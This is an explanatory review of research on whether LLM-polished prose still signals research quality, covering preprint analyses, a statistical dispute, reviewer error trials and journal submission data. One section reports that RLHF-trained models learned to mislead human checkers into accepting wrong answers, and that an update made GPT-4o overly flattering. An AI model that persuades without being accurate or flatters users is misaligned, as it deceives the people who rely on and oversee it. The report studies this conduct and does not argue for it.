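A rise in weak submissions would also make a polished paper less likely to be sound, even if good writing were as informative as before. Suppose the 30 sound papers stay but the weak ones increase from 70 to 170. Only 15% of submissions are now sound, and if the same shares of sound and weak papers are polished as in the first case, a polished paper has a 32% chance of being sound, down from 53%. The number of submissions is growing fast, though nobody knows how many of the additional papers are weak. ICLR, a leading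 machine learning conference, received 7,404 submissions in 2024 and 19,814 in 2026, according to *Certification under Cheap Generation*.

### Evidence from 2.1 million preprints

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether writing quality still indicates research quality. It uses preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities.

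To detect LLM use, they applied essentially the method of Liang and colleagues to single abstracts. For comparison, they took 2,000 abstracts a month from each server, posted between January and October 2022, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if the method estimated that an LLM had modified more than 10% of its abstract.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors posted more papers after they started using LLMs. They dated each author's adoption to the first month with an LLM-assisted abstract and compared adopters with authors who never had one. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains ranged from 23.7%, for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Names and institutions are crude evidence of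 a person's first language, but the pattern is consistent with LLMs mainly saving effort for people writing in a second language.

LLM users also read and cited differently. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million records of people opening arXiv papers to compare visitors arriving from Bing and Google before and after Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened 26.3% more books and slightly newer papers. Authors who adopted LLMs cited 11.9% more books, references about 4.5 months newer, and works with slightly fewer citations. The difference in book citations shrank to between 1% and 7% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared individual papers and also accounted for team size and for who the first or last author was. The preference for newer references mostly remained.

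### A dispute about the output gains

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the dating rule behind the output gains creates an apparent gain even if LLMs have no effect. If an author posts one paper a month on average, at random, and a detector flags 30% of papers, also at random, the month just before the first flag averages only 0.7 papers because it can't include a flagged one. Later months average 1, so output seems to rise by 43% although the author has not changed.

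Renault and colleagues reproduced the arXiv analysis and got an average gain of 0.36, compared with 0.362 in the original. They then replaced the LLM detector with rules that could not detect LLM use. Flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. Running the real detector on papers from before ChatGPT gave 0.11. In a simulation of 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed, the dating rule produced a statistically significant false gain 99.8% of the time.

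Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Its size depends on how often the detector flags papers, and theirs flagged only 14.7%. By the critics' formula, that rate would create a false gain of about 17%, roughly half the original estimate. When Kusumegi and colleagues set the random flags to the same rate, the real detector still gave a gain 0.12 higher than the random flags did.

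The two sides also disagree about why, in one of the original checks, the estimated gain shrank when the team raised the threshold for counting an abstract as LLM-assisted. Renault and colleagues expect this because a stricter detector flags fewer papers and so creates a smaller artefact. The original team attributed the drop to counting light users of LLMs as non-users. The reply provides some support for the team, since the gap between the real detector and random flags grew to 0.18 at the strict threshold.

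The reply also includes estimates that the artefact cannot affect. Scientists whose papers the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, but this estimate has no comparison group. A comparison that included scientists who would adopt LLMs later gave about 7%, which the team considers a lower bound. A gain of 7% to 25% is therefore easier to defend than the original figures. LLMs still might not have caused it, because a scientist with a backlog of results may both write more papers and use an LLM to write them.

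This dispute leaves the finding on writing quality untouched, because that finding does not depend on when an author adopted LLMs.

### The reversal

Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity as the reversed Flesch score in abstracts of at least 100 words. They checked whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on all three servers. Greater complexity went with a higher chance of publication in preprints without signs of LLM help, but with a lower chance in LLM-assisted preprints.

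The team repeated the test on ICLR 2024, which publishes the reviews of every submission, including rejected ones. Across 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews, papers with more complex abstracts tended to receive higher scores when the detector found no LLM help and lower scores when it found some.

The study compares authors writing at the same time, since both groups of preprints date from 2023 and 2024. AIChE's news article on the study, *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, instead describes the reversal as a change from before LLMs to after. In the article, Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's senior authors, says that editors now have to evaluate weaker papers that "look really good on the outside".

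The reversal is statistically clear but small. For an arXiv preprint with a 50% chance of publication, the study's coefficients imply that making the abstract 20 Flesch points harder to read (from 30 to 10, for example) would raise that chance to about 52% if the detector found no LLM help and lower it to about 45% if it did. With controls for field and month of posting, the figures are about 51% and 49%. At ICLR, the same change goes with a score about 0.1 points higher on a 10-point scale without LLM help and about 0.06 points lower with it. An editor who selected papers by the complexity of their abstracts would have done barely better than chance, even among papers without LLM help.

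Good writing may still have been informative, because the study used the Flesch score, which is only a rough stand-in for what reviewers noticed. Reviewers who valued good prose presumably cared about clarity and precision, which the score does not measure.

### What could explain it

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Several other explanations fit the same data.

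Because authors chose whether to use an LLM, the study cannot separate the LLM's effect on a paper from differences between the authors who relied on it and those who didn't. For example, an author with weak results and a deadline may be more likely to have an LLM write the whole abstract, and would have had trouble publishing anyway.

The detector is also more likely to catch careless use of LLMs, and the team acknowledges that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit LLM output. It was trained to recognize GPT-3.5's rewrites, so it would flag an author who kept the LLM's wording but might miss one who rewrote the awkward sentences. Careful users would then end up in the group without signs of LLM help, where complex prose is associated with publication. The team got similar results with detectors based on an older version of GPT-3.5 and on Llama 2, but those would miss carefully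 edited text too.

In LLM-assisted abstracts, complexity may partly reflect how much the LLM wrote. Any abstract above 10% counted as LLM-assisted, so the group ranges from abstracts with a polished sentence or two to entire LLM drafts. The reversal was clear for syllables per word but much weaker for sentence length, so it comes mainly from vocabulary, which LLMs change heavily. It also appeared for promotional words and for participial clauses, such as "revealing a new mechanism" at the end of a sentence, both of which LLMs add. On arXiv, LLM-assisted abstracts had more than twice the share of participial clauses found in other abstracts, and 1.64% of their words were promotional, compared with 0.97%. Authors may simply have done less work on abstracts with more of these features.

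Preprints also differed in how much time they had to get published before the study ended. One posted in May 2024 had only a few weeks. LLM use was rising, so LLM-assisted preprints were newer on average and had less time. Accounting for the month of posting cut the difference in slopes between the two arXiv groups by about two-thirds, from 0.013 to 0.004. The ICLR test avoids this problem because reviewers scored every submission in the same round.

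Even without these problems, the study couldn't show that reviewers were fooled, because it measures a paper's quality by whether reviewers accepted it or how highly they scored it. A fabricated paper that got past its reviewers would count as a success. If complex LLM prose had deceived reviewers, complex LLM-assisted papers should have done better in review, but they did worse. Reviewers may have noticed weak research despite the prose, or they may have recognized LLM writing and marked it down regardless of the research. Finding out how often prose misled reviewers would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on them, such as known errors in the papers.

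Reviewers' scores are noisy, too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that when two committees scored the same papers at NeurIPS 2021, their average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58. It also cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI help, so some scores in the ICLR test are not purely human judgements.

### Style and acceptance at ICLR, 2017 to 2025

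If LLMs were erasing the information in prose, one would expect the link between style and acceptance to weaken after 2022. At ICLR it became stronger. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed 28,358 submissions, treating the 2017 to 2023 conferences as the period before LLMs and 2024 and 2025 as the period after. The deadline for ICLR 2023 fell two months before ChatGPT's release. They ranked papers by each style measure and computed the correlation with acceptance, which would be 0 if style made no difference:

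| Correlation with acceptance | 2017–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | +0.020 | −0.092 |
| Words per sentence | −0.005 | −0.166 |
| Vocabulary diversity | −0.061 | −0.023 |

Before LLMs, style barely mattered, and accepted papers were very slightly easier to read than rejected ones. In 2024 and 2025, accepted papers were harder to read by the Flesch score but had shorter sentences, so their words must have been longer. Jung and colleagues call the new preference "professional but concise" and suggest that LLMs raised the general standard of writing while busy reviewers came to value brevity.

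Kosch and colleagues found that longer words and shorter sentences also became more common at CHI as LLMs came into use. Reviewers might therefore be rewarding prose that an LLM has polished, or the research groups with the best results might also polish their prose the most. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The correlations are also weak. Even the largest, for words per sentence, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in acceptance.

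Kusumegi and colleagues describe the link between complexity and merit in human-written papers as a traditional one that earlier research had also found, but at ICLR before LLMs the link was close to zero and slightly negative. The results for recent years are easier to reconcile with their account. Jung and colleagues did not separate LLM-assisted papers from the rest, so a reward for complex prose in the larger group could hide a small penalty in the other. They also measured whole papers, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured only abstracts.

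### Light polishing and heavy generation

Other analyses of conference papers suggest that the amount of LLM text matters more than whether a paper contains any. *MELD* (2026) introduces an AI-text detector and uses it to sort ICLR abstracts into ten equal groups, from least to most AI-like. Acceptance rates were about the same in the first nine groups and lower in the tenth. A reviewer would have learned something from a very high score, but almost nothing from whether an abstract was slightly or fairly AI-like.

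*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) finds that papers NeurIPS and ICLR did not accept usually had higher average AI scores than accepted ones. Its authors take this as evidence that low-quality AI-generated papers are entering the submission pool. The higher average could come from a few generated papers or from slightly more AI polishing across many rejected papers, but the flat acceptance rates across nine groups make the first explanation more likely.

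*Science or Slop?* (2026) notes that the ICLR 2026 submissions with the most AI text were mostly rejected and rarely appeared on arXiv. A study of preprints would therefore include few of them, and might underestimate how badly heavily generated papers do in review.

### The case that LLM help is not a mark of weak work

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 articles on health informatics, the use of computing in medicine. They trained a classifier on abstracts and LLM rewrites of them, then used it to classify articles published since ChatGPT's release as LLM-assisted or independently written.

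The LLM-assisted articles appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. They had fewer citations in total, but they were newer, and comparisons over equal periods after publication found no consistent difference. They cited more references, on a wider range of topics. Their first authors more often worked outside English-speaking countries, which was the largest difference between the groups. Each LLM-assisted article also covered fewer topics and kept closer to the centre of those topics, which might mean that the articles were clearer about their contribution or more alike.

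Feng and colleagues conclude that LLM help is not simply a marker of weaker or less serious work. Their evidence supports that claim but cannot support a stronger one, because every article in the study had already passed peer review. Suppose journals receive 100 LLM-assisted papers and 100 others, and by the same standard accept 20 of the first group and 40 of the second. The accepted papers would look equally good in print, although the LLM-assisted submissions were weaker overall. Feng and colleagues could be right about published articles while Kusumegi and colleagues are right about preprints.

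Feng and colleagues also set a strict classifier threshold to avoid labelling human writing as LLM-assisted, so many lightly polished articles must have stayed in the independent group, making the groups harder to tell apart. As the team says, impact factors and citations measure recognition rather than soundness. Many articles with flawed statistics appear in high-impact journals and are widely cited.

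### Other signs that reviewers can use

Surface signs of thorough work were changing long before LLMs. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found that most earlier trends continued after 2022. In computer science, the average reference list grew from 682 to 1,261 words, and the share of papers with a standard sequence of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%. Technical terms made up a growing share of the vocabulary in all five disciplines. A long reference list and a tidy structure would therefore have set a paper apart less and less over that decade, even without LLMs. These are averages, and the study did not test whether any of these features are still associated with good research.

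Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer trust prose will rely more on the author's reputation and institution, which would undo some of the benefit LLMs have brought to newcomers and people writing in a second language. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models how this could happen when readers can ignore a paper, spend effort checking it, or trust it without checking. As writing gets easier and papers multiply, checking becomes a greater burden, so readers in the model ignore unknown authors and trust established ones without checking. Conferences such as ICLR have some protection because they hide authors' names from reviewers.

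A better signal than good writing would be something that is still harder to produce for weak work than for sound work. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR submissions with code, data or other supplementary material had an acceptance rate of 44.0%, compared with 32.5% for those without. The correlation between supplying such material and acceptance was 0.116, stronger than for any style measure before LLMs. Supplying it need not have caused the higher rate, since better-organized teams may both share more and do better research. But there is a reason to expect code to work as a signal, because a team that ran the experiment already has the code, while an author who didn't has to invent it. LLMs are now making that easier too.

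## How human readers, reviewers and editors judge AI-polished papers

Good prose may sway reviewers even when they know it is a weak guide to quality, because people judge a text partly by how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency" and have found that it affects other judgements too, such as whether a statement is true. If an LLM makes a paper easier to read, reviewers might think better of the research without knowing why.

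### Easy reading and favourable judgements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to see against the background. People judged the easily visible statements true more often.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that the more complex a text's wording, the less intelligent readers thought its author was, although most undergraduates admit to choosing harder words to seem clever. Readers saw simpler and more complex versions of the same texts, including graduate school applications, research abstracts and a passage by Descartes. Business Insider's *using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent* describes the Descartes experiment, in which students given a simpler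 English translation rated the author as more intelligent than those given a more complex one, even if they knew he was Descartes. A hard-to-read font also lowered ratings, so difficulty alone was enough to make an author seem less able.

In Oppenheimer's last experiment, some readers received a page that was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner. They stopped holding the difficulty against the author and even overcorrected. Reviewers who suspect that an LLM wrote a paper might similarly discount its smooth prose, perhaps so heavily that they mark down sound work.

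None of these readers had to find a mistake in a study. Words that slow down a student may not slow down a specialist, so the size of the effect in peer review is unknown. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict for AI polishing, because LLMs correct grammar and smooth the order of ideas, which should make reading easier, but favour longer words, which should make it harder.

Miletić and Falk recruited 20 researchers in language technology and showed each of them 20 pairs of passages, labelled only A and B. One passage in each pair came from a 2022 paper and the other was GPT-3.5's improved version of it. The researchers chose which passage better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently". Two researchers rated each of the 200 pairs.

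Raters preferred the LLM's version by an average of 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 is the strongest possible preference for the LLM's version. The trustworthiness result was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.054). Specialists therefore found GPT-3.5's versions somewhat clearer despite their longer words, but hardly more believable. The averages don't show how much raters disagreed, as some clearly trusted the human passages more and others the LLM's.

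The pairs were not typical of AI polishing, because Miletić and Falk chose them by hand from the 300 that differed most in style and meaning, and removed those with obvious LLM errors. In interviews, five of the raters generally expressed negative views of LLM writing, and most of the five thought they could guess which passage was the LLM's, though with limited certainty. Yet the ratings as a whole favoured the LLM. What researchers say about AI prose may be a poor guide to how they react to it when it is unlabelled.

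### The same research in two kinds of English

Fluency could also explain why scientists who write in a second language might have more trouble in review, though researchers disagree about whether they do. The linguist Ken Hyland argued in 2016 that there was no convincing direct evidence of it, and later interviews and surveys gave conflicting results. Publication counts cannot settle the question either, because scientists outside English-speaking countries often have less money and equipment as well.

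Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, therefore ran an experiment in which only the English varied. They took four real abstracts about speech and language and edited each to fit the usual standards of academic English. For the second version, one Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. The team then edited the result to keep the scientific content the same and the text understandable, but with phrases like "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars in the field, who knew nothing about the authors, rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale from "fundamentally unacceptable" to "top level of research".

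In the preregistered analysis, abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings (p = 0.048). Raters were much more likely to call them "poor" and much less likely to call them "fair", but the differences were small at the top of the scale.

The evidence is much weaker than that result suggests. Of the 102 people who responded, six saw no abstracts because of an error and 43 rated none. That left 53, of whom 37 rated all four. Because of a second error, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, so only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. For those two, the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it came from one abstract. The other was rated about equally in both versions.

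The team compared pairs of abstracts across the two groups of raters, which it thinks is the analysis that best fits the faulty data. Raters who saw two of the four abstracts in non-standard English scored those two below the others, while raters who saw all four in standard English did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the team devised the test after seeing the data and describes the results overall as inconclusive.

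The experiment also has two other limitations. The team made the English worse than that of most second-language scholars whose work they knew, so the penalty for an ordinary manuscript should be smaller. They also did not check that readers understood both versions equally well, and a reader who misread a sentence could have had a legitimate reason to give the abstract a lower score.

If reviewers do have this bias against shaky English, AI polishing keeps them from unfairly marking down sound work, but it also makes them more likely to accept weak work that the bias would have led them to reject.

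### How many flaws reviewers found before AI

Reviewers missed most errors long before LLMs could write a paper. Editors of medical journals tested this by deliberately adding errors to manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 review, nobody found more than five.

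The trial mainly tested whether hiding authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, improved their work. Neither helped them find more weaknesses. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the trial found no significant differences between any of the groups.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers. Some reviewers received training, either face to face or with a self-taught package. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they reviewed before the training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training made little difference.

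These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the other eight errors. But reviewers who recommended rejection still found more errors than those who did not. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

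Reviewers also miss problems with a paper's central conclusion. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

Journals use several reviewers partly to make up for such misses. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given major error, roughly the average for the first *BMJ* paper, and reviewers find errors independently of each other, the chance that all three of a paper's reviewers miss it is:

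0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 36%

The real figure is probably higher, because some errors are harder to spot than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. A paper with nine major errors would therefore often reach the editor with at least three that no reviewer had caught, even if no LLM had polished its prose.

That baseline matters when people blame AI for flawed papers that get through review. The papers in these trials were readable and competently written, since Godlee and colleagues started from one that a journal had already accepted. If careful prose hides errors, it may have hidden some of these. But the trials did not vary the prose, so they cannot show how many errors reviewers missed because of it.

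### A randomized trial of AI-written abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of abstracts. They chose 45 papers from eight leading computer science conferences of 2024. GPT-4o extracted the passages needed for an abstract from each paper, then wrote a new abstract from them. The team paid 297 people with some background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, 891 in total, for an imaginary conference. They randomly assigned whether participants edited the published abstracts or GPT-4o's versions, and whether they were told which kind they had.

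Editors earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep editors from using another LLM. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students or people with graduate degrees, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing which source the editor had started from. They scored from 0 to 100 how well the edited abstract presented the research. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and an abstract needed votes from at least two of its three reviewers.

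| Share of edited abstracts that reviewers accepted | Editor did not know the source | Editor knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o abstract | 70.6% | 77.3% |

The source of the abstract made no significant difference to the reviewers' decisions. Most of the text in the second row was still the LLM's own, and the AI-text detector Pangram still labeled about four in five of the edited GPT-4o abstracts as AI-generated.

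However, the trial cannot rule out a modest effect. Editors who did not know the source accepted the GPT-4o abstracts 2.4 percentage points less often. With about 225 abstracts in each group, a rough calculation puts the difference between 11 points lower and 6 points higher.

Editors who knew that an LLM had written the abstract they were editing did slightly better than those who did not, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Hazra and colleagues attribute the difference partly to editing effort, since abstracts with more edits had a better chance of acceptance. But the editors who knew changed less of the abstract on average (about 211 characters, compared with 245), which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

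The editors' reactions to the text may be more informative than the acceptance rates. When they were not told the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the GPT-4o abstracts than in the published ones. They also rated the GPT-4o abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and were more confident that reviewers would accept them. Readability explained much of that extra confidence, as research on processing fluency predicts. The pattern did not hold for people with doctorates, who edited the AI text more heavily than the human text. Experienced researchers may be harder to impress with smooth prose, which is somewhat reassuring because journals usually choose them as reviewers.

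The trial did not test whether AI writing hides flaws in research. Hazra and colleagues deliberately chose 45 papers that had passed peer review at selective conferences, to separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the research. Reviewers never saw the full papers and were not asked to judge the research. They judged only whether one abstract presented a study as well as another.

The scoring rule also makes the acceptance rates hard to interpret. A score of 50 meant that the two abstracts were equally good but counted as a rejection, so a reviewer who saw no difference between a lightly edited abstract and the published one would have been counted as rejecting the edited one. Reviewers also earned a bonus for scoring close to other reviewers, which rewards agreement more than independent judgement.

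### Wrong answers that people believe

One experiment did use wrong content, but it tested AI answers, not scientific papers. Companies train LLMs partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an LLM's answers and it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes each to check answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

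The models in that experiment were small and dated from the early years of chat assistants, and today's are far more accurate. But the problem of training for approval has also appeared in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and named a new training signal based on users' ratings as one likely cause.

Wen and colleagues showed that an LLM can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The closest parallel for scientific papers is an author who asks an LLM to make a manuscript more convincing, which was the kind of request most likely to change the meaning of sentences in the test by Wu and colleagues. However, a reviewer has hours instead of the minutes allowed in Wen and colleagues' experiment and usually knows the subject, and an LLM that polishes a paper starts from somebody else's argument. The experiment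 therefore doesn't show how often a more persuasive manuscript would fool a reviewer.

### What happened at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account so far of how a journal's editors and reviewers dealt with AI writing. The AI task force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed all 6,957 first-round submissions between January 2021 and February 2026 and 10,389 reviews. It used Pangram to score each submission's abstract from 0% to 100%, with higher scores indicating stronger signs of AI writing.

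Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023, whereas the pandemic had produced a 20% rise. The earlier period includes a full year after ChatGPT's release, which may make the increase look smaller than it was. After the release, submissions with scores below 15% fell, but growth in every category above 15% offset that fall and accounted for the overall increase. Some of these authors would presumably have submitted a paper without AI, so the figures do not show how many papers exist only because of LLMs.

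Abstracts also became much harder to read by the Flesch score, which fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026 after years of little change. Submissions with higher AI scores had longer words, more jargon and more verbs turned into nouns, such as "operationalization". They also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI has made the writing worse. However, Miletić and Falk's readers rated AI-improved passages as clearer even though the words were longer, which is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion.

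Editors at the journal rejected heavily AI-written papers much more often. The table covers the 4,715 submissions since ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Average readability (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −1.27 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Authors invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
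| Sent to review, no outcome counted | 6% | 12% | 15% | 32% |

The last row is the number of papers that editors sent to review minus the rejections and invitations. Most of these remaining papers were probably still waiting for a decision, which was more common among heavily AI-written papers because they tend to be newer. The 3.2% is therefore somewhat too low. If the waiting papers do as well as those already decided, it will rise to just under 5%, still far below the figure for papers with low AI scores.

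The same gap makes another of the journal's figures misleading. Among papers with a counted outcome, reviewers and editors rejected 85% of the heavily AI-written ones and 77% of those with low scores. As a share of all papers that went to review, the rates were 57.6% and 72.5%, which makes the heavily AI-written papers seem to do better at that stage.

Light use of AI carried no penalty. Papers scoring 15% to 30% had the lowest rate of desk rejection and the highest rate of invitations to revise, although the higher invitation rate could be due to chance. A paper can score low even if its authors used AI a good deal. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline sections and improve phrasing in their own article, which scored 8.8% after extensive revision. The scores also come from abstracts, so some papers with a human-looking abstract may have an AI-written body. A check of 230 full manuscripts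 found that abstract and full-text scores usually agreed on average but often differed for individual papers.

### Why editors rejected more of these papers

Editors might have rejected papers because of the AI writing, or because the research was weak and its authors happened to use more AI. Gartenberg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing papers that the same editors handled in the same quarter and accounting for readability. They found that a score of 100% rather than 0% was associated with a desk-rejection rate 27 points higher, and they infer that editors were noticing problems with the research itself. But editors may dislike AI prose for reasons that readability formulas don't measure. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors recognized the papers as AI-written, though they did not ask the editors.

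Accounting for where the authors worked reduced the difference to 19 points. Teams whose members all worked in countries where English is not the native language had a desk rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams, with AI scores and readability held equal. AI use did not narrow that gap. Polishing should have helped if imperfect English were the main cause, so much of the gap probably comes from topic, methods or fit with the journal. Alternatively, AI may have corrected the English but brought a penalty of its own. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI use was associated with more rejections for teams with members in English-speaking countries, but not for other teams.

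When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author that had high and low AI scores, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant, but papers with harder prose were still rejected more often. This suggests that heavy AI use is mainly a sign of authors whose papers the journal would have rejected anyway. But probably few authors submitted several papers with very different scores, so the comparison may have missed a real effect.

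Career incentives offer a partial explanation of who these authors are. Many business schools reward publication in a list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*, that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank schools. The team identified 48 schools whose publications in those journals rose most after the ranking began in 2005 and matched them with 48 schools that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more to the ranking increased their submissions more than the others did. The increase was entirely in papers with AI scores above 15%. The team acknowledges that the change in a school's publication record 20 years ago is a crude measure of its incentives. The result was weaker but still held without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

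Gartenberg and colleagues propose two reasons why heavy AI use could accompany weak papers. An author with a poor manuscript may turn to AI as a last resort, hoping that polish will make up for missing work. Or an author may accept the LLM's output without much thought, which makes the paper worse. If the first explanation is right, editors who banned AI writing would receive the same weak papers in worse English.

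### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers at the journal use AI too. By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews showed some sign of it. To find out how these reviews differ, the task force counted words related to theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods. It then compared reviews of the same paper, accounting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing emphasized theory more and data less, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Differences in the other three topics were too small to distinguish from chance. The AI-written reviews were about the same length as the others, but their Flesch scores were far lower.

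When the team plotted each review by its mix of topics, the 118 reviews with scores above 70% covered a narrower range than those with no sign of AI. The shift away from data is more worrying, since many serious flaws lie in the data. Still, the counts measure which words reviewers use, not which problems they find. A review can repeat "sample" ten times without mentioning that the sample is biased, or use the word once to point out the bias.

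There was little sign that AI-written reviews changed editors' decisions. A paper whose reviews were all fully AI-written was an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to be rejected than one with fully human reviews, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 9 points less likely to 15 points more likely. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. Doing so takes time, and the journal increased its deputy editors, who screen new submissions, from six to eleven and doubled its active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

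### Rejecting more papers and missing fewer flaws

High rejection rates for AI-written papers don't show that peer review is coping. A journal's records list the papers it rejected but not the flaws that everybody missed, and more flawed papers can get through even when the rejection rate rises. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 seriously flawed papers a year and rejected 90. If AI tools now bring it 200 and it rejects 184, its rejection rate for flawed papers has risen from 90% to 92%, but it accepts 16 of them instead of 10.

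The records also do not show what happened to flawed papers whose authors used AI skilfully. A fabricated study with a carefully edited abstract would probably get a low AI score and look like any other paper in the first two columns of the table. Nearly all the articles that *Organization Science* has published score below 15%, which Gartenberg and colleagues find reassuring. These scores show that heavily AI-written abstracts rarely make it into the journal, but they are not evidence that the articles are sound, because Pangram only estimates whether AI wrote the text.

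A flawed paper that one journal rejects can still be published elsewhere. The team searched for papers that the journal had rejected and found few in print, probably because many were still under review at other journals. They found 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% and 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. The first group was only about eight papers, too few to support a firm conclusion, and none of them had appeared in a selective journal.

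To measure how often prose misleads reviewers, researchers need papers whose flaws they know in advance. Neither these records nor Kusumegi and colleagues' study of preprints can provide them. The medical trials used such papers but did not vary the prose, while Hazra and colleagues varied the prose but used only sound papers. An experiment that varied the prose of papers with known flaws could test directly whether polish hides errors.

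A study of whether AI polishing makes flawed research harder for reviewers to detect would start with real manuscripts in uneven English, because an LLM can do little for prose that is already good. The researchers would plant major errors in one copy of each manuscript and leave another copy sound. They would then have an LLM polish both copies, giving four versions of each paper. People would need to check that the LLM had not fixed, softened or removed the planted errors, because rewriting often alters meaning. Each reviewer would see one version during normal peer review, and the researchers would record the errors they found and their recommendation.

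The sound copies are needed for comparison. Suppose that polishing raises the acceptance rate of flawed papers from 20% to 30%. If the rate for sound papers also rises, from 50% to 60%, reviewers have become more generous to all papers. If it stays at 50%, they have become worse at telling sound papers from flawed ones. Counting the errors that reviewers list would show whether they missed more flaws or noticed them and were more forgiving.

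The *BMJ* trial suggests how many reviewers this would take. For its first paper, the number of major errors that each reviewer found had a standard deviation of 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of half an error per reviewer, from about 2.6 to 2.1, each group would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9² / 0.5² ≈ 226 reviewers

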